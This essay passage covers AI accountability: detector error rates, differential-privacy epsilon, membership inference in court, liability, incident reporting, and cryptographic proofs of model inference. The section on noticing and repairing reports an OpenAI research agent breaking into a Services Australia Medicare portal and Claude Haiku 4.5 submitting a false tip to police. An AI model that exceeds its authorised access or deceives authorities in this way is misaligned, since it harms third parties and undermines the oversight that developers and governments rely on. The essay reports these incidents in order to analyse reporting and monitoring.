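Other evidence can prevent many of the false accusations that a stricter threshold would, while missing fewer AI essays. At the original setting, the detector is 80 times as likely to flag an AI essay as a human one, so a flag raises the odds that an essay is AI-written from 2:98 to 160:98. Suppose the student then can't explain the essay's argument, and that this is, for illustration, ten times as common among students who had AI write their essays. The odds rise to 1,600:98, a probability of 94 percent, though nervous students may also do badly. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if errors in the two pieces of evidence are independent. Running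 the same detector on the same essay again adds nothing, and a teacher who already knows about the flag may mistake ordinary hesitation for evasion.

Even certainty about the watermark would not prove that a student cheated, because a student who only had Claude translate an essay may have broken no rule. An accused student must therefore have a hearing before someone who knows the course's rules and is willing to believe the student. To prepare, the student needs to know what text the detector examined, what settings it used and how often it errs on texts of that length.

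The accused should also be able to appeal to someone who can overturn the finding and who did not choose the threshold. This helps the university too, because several successful appeals may be its first sign that the detector errs more often than promised.

### How officials and companies choose epsilon

The US Census Bureau's choice of epsilon for the 2020 census is an older but unusually public case. A committee of senior officials made the decision. In April 2021 the Bureau released test data with a total epsilon of 12.2 and asked for comments. Many data users, including people who draw election districts, wanted more accurate counts for small places and small groups. In June the committee settled on 19.61 for the redistricting data, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing.

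An epsilon of 12.2 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of up to about 200,000, and an epsilon of 19.61 by a factor of more than 300 million. These are worst cases for all the redistricting tables together, and each table gets only a share of the total. Still, an epsilon of 19.61 formally guarantees an individual very little, so the case for the Bureau's method has to rest partly on how well it resists real attacks.

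States, demographers, civil rights groups and tribal nations could all comment, and Alabama sued to stop the method but failed to get an injunction. Most of the pressure came from people who wanted accuracy, which helps explain why the number went up. People who wanted their own answers kept private had no comparable lobby. But the Bureau did publish the number and the test data, so outsiders could see what they were arguing about.

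The economists John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and Ian Schmutte had proposed a principle for such decisions in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2019). They argued that society should give up privacy for accuracy until the next small gain in accuracy is no longer worth the privacy lost. This is sensible, but someone still has to weigh one person's loss of privacy against another person's benefit from a better-placed school.

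The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't do that weighing either. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) explain how to examine a claim of differential privacy but set no general maximum for epsilon. They arrange what an evaluator should check in a pyramid, with epsilon and the privacy unit at the top. Both depend on the layers below, which include correct software, security and how the organisation collected the data. A hospital that buys a model trained with differential privacy can learn from the guidelines what to ask the seller, but has to decide for itself whether an epsilon of 8 is good enough for its patients.

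Language model developers can choose epsilon without a public consultation like the Bureau's. Google's epsilon of 2 for VaultGemma can't be compared directly with the Bureau's 19.61, because the unit Google protects is a sequence of text, while the Bureau protects a whole record for a person or a home. A rule that capped epsilon without specifying the unit would give developers a reason to choose a smaller one.

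### What a court can order

In court, the opposing party can challenge a test's reported error rate. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an imaginary trial in which an investigator uses membership inference to argue that a company trained a model on private records. The investigator shows the judge that the test has a low false positive rate on a large dataset. The company then presents new records that closely resemble the disputed ones but that everyone agrees it can't have used, for instance because they appeared only after training. The test flags many of these too, and the judge dismisses the case.

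The company doesn't need to know how the investigator's test works. It looks for records that its own model represents internally in nearly the same way as the disputed ones, because these are hard to tell apart with a test based on the model's behaviour. Rezaei and Liu found false positive rates on such records up to several thousand times the overall rate. They worked mainly with images, so the figure may differ for text, but a newspaper would face the same objection if a test flagged its article and also flagged similar articles that the developer never had.

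Forensic scientists have had to learn that the chance of a false match depends on the pool of possible sources. DNA experts calculate the chance of a random match within the relevant population, because some genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. Studies of firearm matching had always included the right gun among the candidates. When one study dropped that condition, the false positive rate rose from 0.02 to 1.5 percent.

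Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of how a false positive rate measured on other texts can mislead a judge. Suppose a developer did not train its model on a certain book, but randomness in training still gave the model a 50% chance of assigning that book a suspiciously low loss. Every other book outside the training data always gets a high loss. An investigator who checks the test on those other books will measure a false positive rate of zero, but the chance of wrongly accusing the developer of training on this book is 50%.

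Rezaei and Liu conclude that membership inference is suitable for an investigation, where it can lead to further evidence, but should not be the only basis for a verdict. Courts can obtain that further evidence by ordering a company to open its records. When the New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI, their side searched the training data on machines that OpenAI provided. Their lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours on this, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their work, apparently by accident. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the newspapers could look for their articles in the answers. Such an order can settle questions that no outside test could, but it also exposes the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

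The authors who sued Anthropic based their case on what the company had downloaded, not on how its model behaved. The court found that Anthropic had obtained more than seven million pirated books, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The settlement got final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

Proof that a developer used a work doesn't show that the developer broke the law. The Rio Times reports that two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies had made fair use of books, though one of them said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI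 and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance). For now, a planted string or a watermark with a sound false positive rate may be most useful early in a case, to persuade a judge that searching the developer's records is justified.

### Writing a rule that someone can keep

No guard can satisfy a law that says a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Amer and colleagues recommend that such rules instead set a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary, and name who reviews the mistakes. For example, a hospital might accept a wrong dose in at most one in 10,000 answers to its nurses' ordinary questions, require that a skilled tester fail to extract a dangerous answer in a full day, and have a pharmacist review every reported error.

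Few politicians would want to publicly accept an error rate of one in 10,000, but banning errors doesn't prevent them. It only means that nobody has chosen how many to accept, and that a regulator can find every developer in breach and pick which ones to punish. A more serious objection to a permitted rate is that a developer could use it as an excuse and tell an injured patient that the system was within its limits. Amer and colleagues reject that defence too, and regard it as a moral failure to use either the promise of a perfect guardrail or the impossibility of one to escape responsibility.

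They ask anyone who proposes a system or a restriction three questions:

- What, precisely, is being assured? The answer should separate what someone has proved from what someone has measured and what people merely expect.
- What might the restriction cost? Withheld answers can do harm too, and refusing more often does not guarantee safety.
- Who can question and repair the system? These people need enough information, time and authority to challenge a result, change the rule or suspend the system.

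The hospital's rule answers the first question fairly well. It doesn't address the second, because it sets no limit on how often the chatbot may refuse to give a nurse a dose. It answers the third only if the pharmacist can switch the chatbot off. Amer and colleagues cite Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A pharmacist with one free afternoon to review 400 error reports would be in that position.

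### Is the developer responsible for everything?

If safety were a property of the model, a company's responsibility would be easier to define. The company would guarantee that the model was safe, pay for the damage if the guarantee failed, and owe nothing otherwise. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with few exceptions, safety does not belong to the model, and they think people still believe it does because the belief is convenient.

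Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is near and that the details are attached, which an honest colleague could also write. The harm is in the attachment, which the model isn't given, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as in the software that scans incoming mail. They accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is wrong however it is used, and that models should refuse to produce it.

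Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements against either don't help. Other industries work this way. Regulators review a manufacturer's drug trials before the drug can go on sale, even though its safety also depends on the doctor who prescribes it and the patient who takes it.

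The argument that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse is also weaker for agents than it was for the chatbots of 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds the attachment and sends both to 5,000 strangers has access to most of the facts that make the campaign criminal. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the model's behaviour alone can't settle who should be liable. They admit that nobody yet has a good way to divide liability for misuse. As a start, they would require whoever hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it, since misuse is much easier to detect from an account's history than from a single request.

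They wrote mainly about people who misuse models, and said the argument applies less strongly to accidents. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, nobody was misusing the models, but the developers still had to find out what their own agents had done.

### Noticing, telling and repairing

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

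| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |
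| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |

An execution monitor might have prevented the breach, but its rule would have been hard to write. A list of approved websites is easy to enforce, yet an agent researching medical spending ought to visit sites like a statistics portal. The rule would have had to allow ordinary queries and block those that made the server carry out instructions, even though nobody knew the server had this weakness.

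Once the agent was inside Services Australia's systems, no theorem could help the agency. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident, which is easier to understand given that its review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. It then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and that delay is harder to excuse because the agency couldn't start checking its own servers until it knew. It needed to make those checks even though OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

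The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It found that officials were also slow to consider what the incident meant for policy, because the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed for a new kind of incident like this one.

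In the other, smaller incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July, as Fortune reported in October 2026 in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The police system happened to mark the tip as spam, which limited the harm. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", a complaint that The Business Times also covered that month in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which was a real repair but came only after the company had noticed the problem.

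Australia's review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. An institution would also have to choose how long that time is and when it starts. The EU's data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach of personal data. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The 54 days before that would still have been legal, and a developer that never looked at its logs would never have had to report anything. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a related problem in safety testing, where a developer may be better off not finding out what its model can do. A reporting deadline therefore needs a duty to look for incidents, and perhaps some protection for companies that report them. The review suggests exploring such protection, and Bot Mutiny's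 *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the recommendation extends to near misses.

The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people able to do those checks would come from.

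Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach. The review proposes that officials consider a new offence for companies whose models cause harm that the companies did not take reasonable steps to prevent. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". If parliament creates the offence, courts will have to decide which steps were reasonable. A verified monitor would be good evidence that a developer took such steps, but a prosecutor could still ask who was reading the monitor's alerts.

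## Can proofs let outsiders check what a developer claims to have done?

Regulators, courts and customers get much of what they know about a developer's conduct from the developer. They often can't even check which model answered a question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the answer on its way to the user, and that users can't reliably detect either from the text alone. Auditors can't tell whether the model they tested is the one the public later gets. Cryptographers have two tools for such problems, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

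### Sealing a record

A commitment is a sealed record that its author can open later but cannot change. Suppose a developer runs each day's logs through a hash function and publishes the result, a string of 64 characters. A month later an investigator asks for the logs and runs the same function on them. If the developer has changed even one character, the strings won't match, and finding altered logs that give the same string would take more computing power than anyone has.

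The string also has to hide the data it was computed from. If a company commits to the name of one of 50 countries by hashing the name alone, anyone can hash all 50 names and see which one matches the string. The company therefore adds a long random number to the name before hashing, and reveals that number only when it opens the commitment.

A developer can seal a model's weights the same way and later reveal only some of them. It hashes the weights in blocks, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one string is left. With a billion blocks, the pairing takes 30 rounds, so the developer can show that a block was among the sealed weights by revealing that block and about 30 strings.

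### Proving without showing

Developers of closed models don't want to reveal any of their weights. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim about sealed contents is true and reveals nothing else about them.

Suppose Ana has solved a sudoku that Ben believes is impossible, and she wants to convince him without revealing the solution. She secretly swaps the digits throughout, for example turning every 1 into a 7 and every 7 into a 4, and seals each of the 81 digits in its own envelope. Ben then chooses one of 28 checks at random. He can open one of the 9 rows, 9 columns or 9 boxes, which should contain nine different digits, or he can open the cells whose digits the puzzle already prints, where a single swap should account for every digit. Because of the swap, he learns nothing else about the solution. If Ana has no solution, at least one of the checks must fail, so Ben catches her with a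 probability of at least 1 in 28. Over 500 rounds, each with a new swap and new envelopes, she would escape detection with a probability of at most (27/28)<sup>500</sup>, or about 1 in 80 million.

With a language model, the envelopes hold the weights and every intermediate result. Each result must follow from earlier numbers by the model's arithmetic. Opening a few envelopes would usually miss one wrong number among billions, so the software first turns the numbers into curves. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so comparing them at a random point almost always reveals that they differ. The curves in a real proof can cross more often, but only at a tiny share of the possible points. The software picks the points using a hash of the developer's own messages, so nobody has to ask questions and anyone can check the finished proof later.

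### Did the audited model write this answer?

A developer could commit to its weights, prove during an audit that each answer came from them, and later attach the same kind of proof to the answers it sends customers. If all the proofs match one commitment, the customers are getting the audited model.

Anthropic released a prototype of such a system, FlashProve, in November 2026. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a rival system of the same name from the company MoonMath.ai. Most of the table's figures for FlashProve come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the figures for Sable come from Solberg (2026).

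| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion weights) |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing compared with an ordinary answer | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
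| Weights stay secret | Yes | No |

The overheads aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic measured against widely used serving software and Solberg against a purpose-built engine. Llama 4 Maverick seems to be the largest model with published costs per request, although *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already translated a DeepSeek model into provable form. Proving times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion weights. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of a model more than four times that size in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents.

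The two systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only the single most likely next token after a given text, and not the random choices a model normally makes when it picks words. Sable covers every token of an answer, as well as the random choices and where the answer stops. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

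FlashProve and Sable both need a slightly different model from the one developers normally run. Computers round after most steps, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, and a busy server may change the order. One such difference can change a word and then every word after it. Both systems therefore prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and rounds by fixed rules. On Wikipedia text, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original model at 86.3 percent of positions. An auditor should test the whole-number version, because the proofs cover that one.

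In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) runs the model as usual and afterwards proves only random samples of its work, allowing for rounding. Song wants a cheat's chance of success to stay below about one in a trillion even after 2<sup>64</sup> attempts. If half the work is faulty, each sample misses it half the time, so 105 samples all miss it with probability 2<sup>−105</sup>, which meets that target. Detecting faults in a tenth of the work takes 691 samples. Song's default is 105, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, make far more than half of the work faulty. In the largest complete test with hidden weights and Song's lighter security setting, the proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

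A regulator can check a random sample of answers instead of requiring a proof of every one. Suppose a provider commits to all its answers, and the regulator then picks 300 at random and demands proofs. If all 300 proofs are valid, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the answers came from the wrong model. At Sable's price for answers of 4,096 tokens, those 300 proofs cost about $19. The high cost per answer is therefore a much weaker objection to random checks than to proving every answer.

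### Proving what went into a model

A developer could also commit to its training data, its training program and the finished weights, and prove that the program produced those weights from that data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that begins this way. Auditors can then request any calculation on the committed data or weights, along with a proof that the developer did it correctly. A publisher could find out whether its article is in the data without inspecting the rest, and without relying on the statistical tests that outsiders run on a finished model. A customer could check whether a developer that advertises differential privacy added the noise it requires.

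Few developers could prove a full training run today, because the proof has to cover every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes of proving per step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps would take nearly three years, even before allowing for its greater size. Proofs of differentially private training have taken around 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Fine-tuning is a more realistic target because it is much shorter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a proof that a developer used only permitted data, skipped no updates and kept to agreed quotas.

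Liang and colleagues prove a model's test result instead of how it was trained. The developer first commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them without revealing the weights. The score could be the probability the model assigns to a refusal after each of a set of dangerous requests. If the auditor keeps the texts secret until the developer has committed to the weights, the developer can't have trained the model on them.

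For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took under half a second. A complete proof would take longer. Even at 131 seconds each, proving 10,000 test texts one after another would take 15 days.

### Trusting the chip

Hardware attestation takes much less computation, because the chip runs the model in the normal way and then signs a statement about what it ran. Some processors can close off part of their memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or change it. The chip hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer, and outsiders check the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

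*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses this for safety tests. The developer loads its weights, the auditor loads the test questions, and neither sees what the other loaded. The chip runs the test, and the signed result goes into a public registry. The prototype ran on Llama 3.1.

People who use attestation have to trust the manufacturer. Song objects that it depends on the manufacturer's keys and internal software, and on the chip not leaking secrets, for instance through its timing. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that Nvidia's H100 is not protected against sophisticated physical attacks. This weakness may be acceptable when the chip is in a reputable company's data centre and the dispute is over a customer's bill, but it is less acceptable when the chip's owner has a laboratory and a strong motive to tamper with it.

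### What a valid proof leaves open

Each of these methods shows that a certain program ran on certain data. If an audited model gives a customer dangerous advice, a valid proof shows that the advice came from that model. Proving that a system behaves safely also requires a specification of safe behaviour, which a commitment does not provide.

The data a developer commits to may also be incomplete. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes the case of a developer who chooses or forges that dataset. Suppose a developer has another model rewrite a million pirated books and trains only on the rewritten versions. The developer can then truthfully prove that its data contains none of the original books. A commitment to logs has the same gap, because it shows that nobody changed the logs after sealing them, but not that the logs are complete.

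### Proof in place of trust

The case for relying on proofs wherever possible starts from the failings of institutions, which can be slow. A regulator may come to depend on the companies it supervises, and an auditor who hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient. Song dismisses even a provider's signed receipts, since they come from the party that might be cheating. Solberg points out that anyone can check a cryptographic proof at any later time, without access to the model's weights. If an official ignores a failed proof, a newspaper or a competitor can run the same check and publish the result. Proofs can also be less intrusive. A court made OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations so that newspapers could search them, whereas a proof could in principle answer a narrow question about those conversations without showing them to anyone.

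But someone has to make the developer produce the proof. OpenAI had a working text watermark for years before a law gave it a reason to use one, and proofs that expose cheaper substitutes are even less attractive to a company. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, shows how lawmakers might start. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as relying on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Proofs could make some of that verification cheaper if the government asks for them.

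Someone also has to choose what claim to prove. Song's default setting tolerates faults in almost half the work, which a regulator might consider far too lenient for medical advice. Developers release new models often, so somebody must record which commitment belongs to the audited one. Otherwise, a developer could give every customer a valid proof about a model nobody has tested. FlashProve's commitment to a model covers only about 16 million requests, after which the developer needs a new commitment and outsiders need evidence that the weights are the same. People also have to check the verification software. Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, computer-checked protocol and running code all match, and someone has to read the formal statements by hand to check.

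A missing proof is hard to interpret. Solberg's whole-number model is undefined on some conceivable inputs. Tests on millions of tokens found no such inputs, but a provider could still refuse to answer by claiming to have received one. A customer can check that claim if the weights are public. If they are secret, someone with authority has to decide whether the provider had a technical fault or was hiding something, and what penalty should follow.

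These replies show that proofs need institutions, but the case for proofs still stands. A regulator that only has to register a commitment and demand 300 random proofs has fewer chances to ignore problems than one that spends months inside a company, and outsiders can more easily tell when it does.

### Agreements between rivals

Rival states are the hardest case, because neither trusts the other's institutions and no court can make them open their records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that even after a severe crisis, states might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance. In talks on AI in September 2026, the US and China proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). No proof can enforce such notification, because a government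 can keep quiet about an incident.

Proofs are better suited to checking limits on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, compares two approaches. States could show that monitored chips run only permitted models, which would support a joint pause on training, or that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum amount of computing. The second approach would let some training continue but is arguably harder to verify. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into the first.

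Both approaches need to account for chips that a state hasn't declared. Suppose a state owns 100,000 chips and declares 90,000. It could give flawless proofs of everything the 90,000 did while it trained a forbidden model on the other 10,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars on evading such checks. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have to look for the missing chips, which they can do by tracking chip sales and electricity use.

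Hardware attestation is weakest between rival governments. If an American company holds the keys, Chinese officials have to trust that the US government can't obtain a false signature, and American officials have to trust a chip in a Chinese building, where engineers can take it apart. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require either side to trust a chip, so the extra computation they need is easier to justify between governments than in a dispute between a company and its customers. But if a proof fails, the other government has to decide for itself whether to demand an inspection, wait for an explanation or resume its own training.
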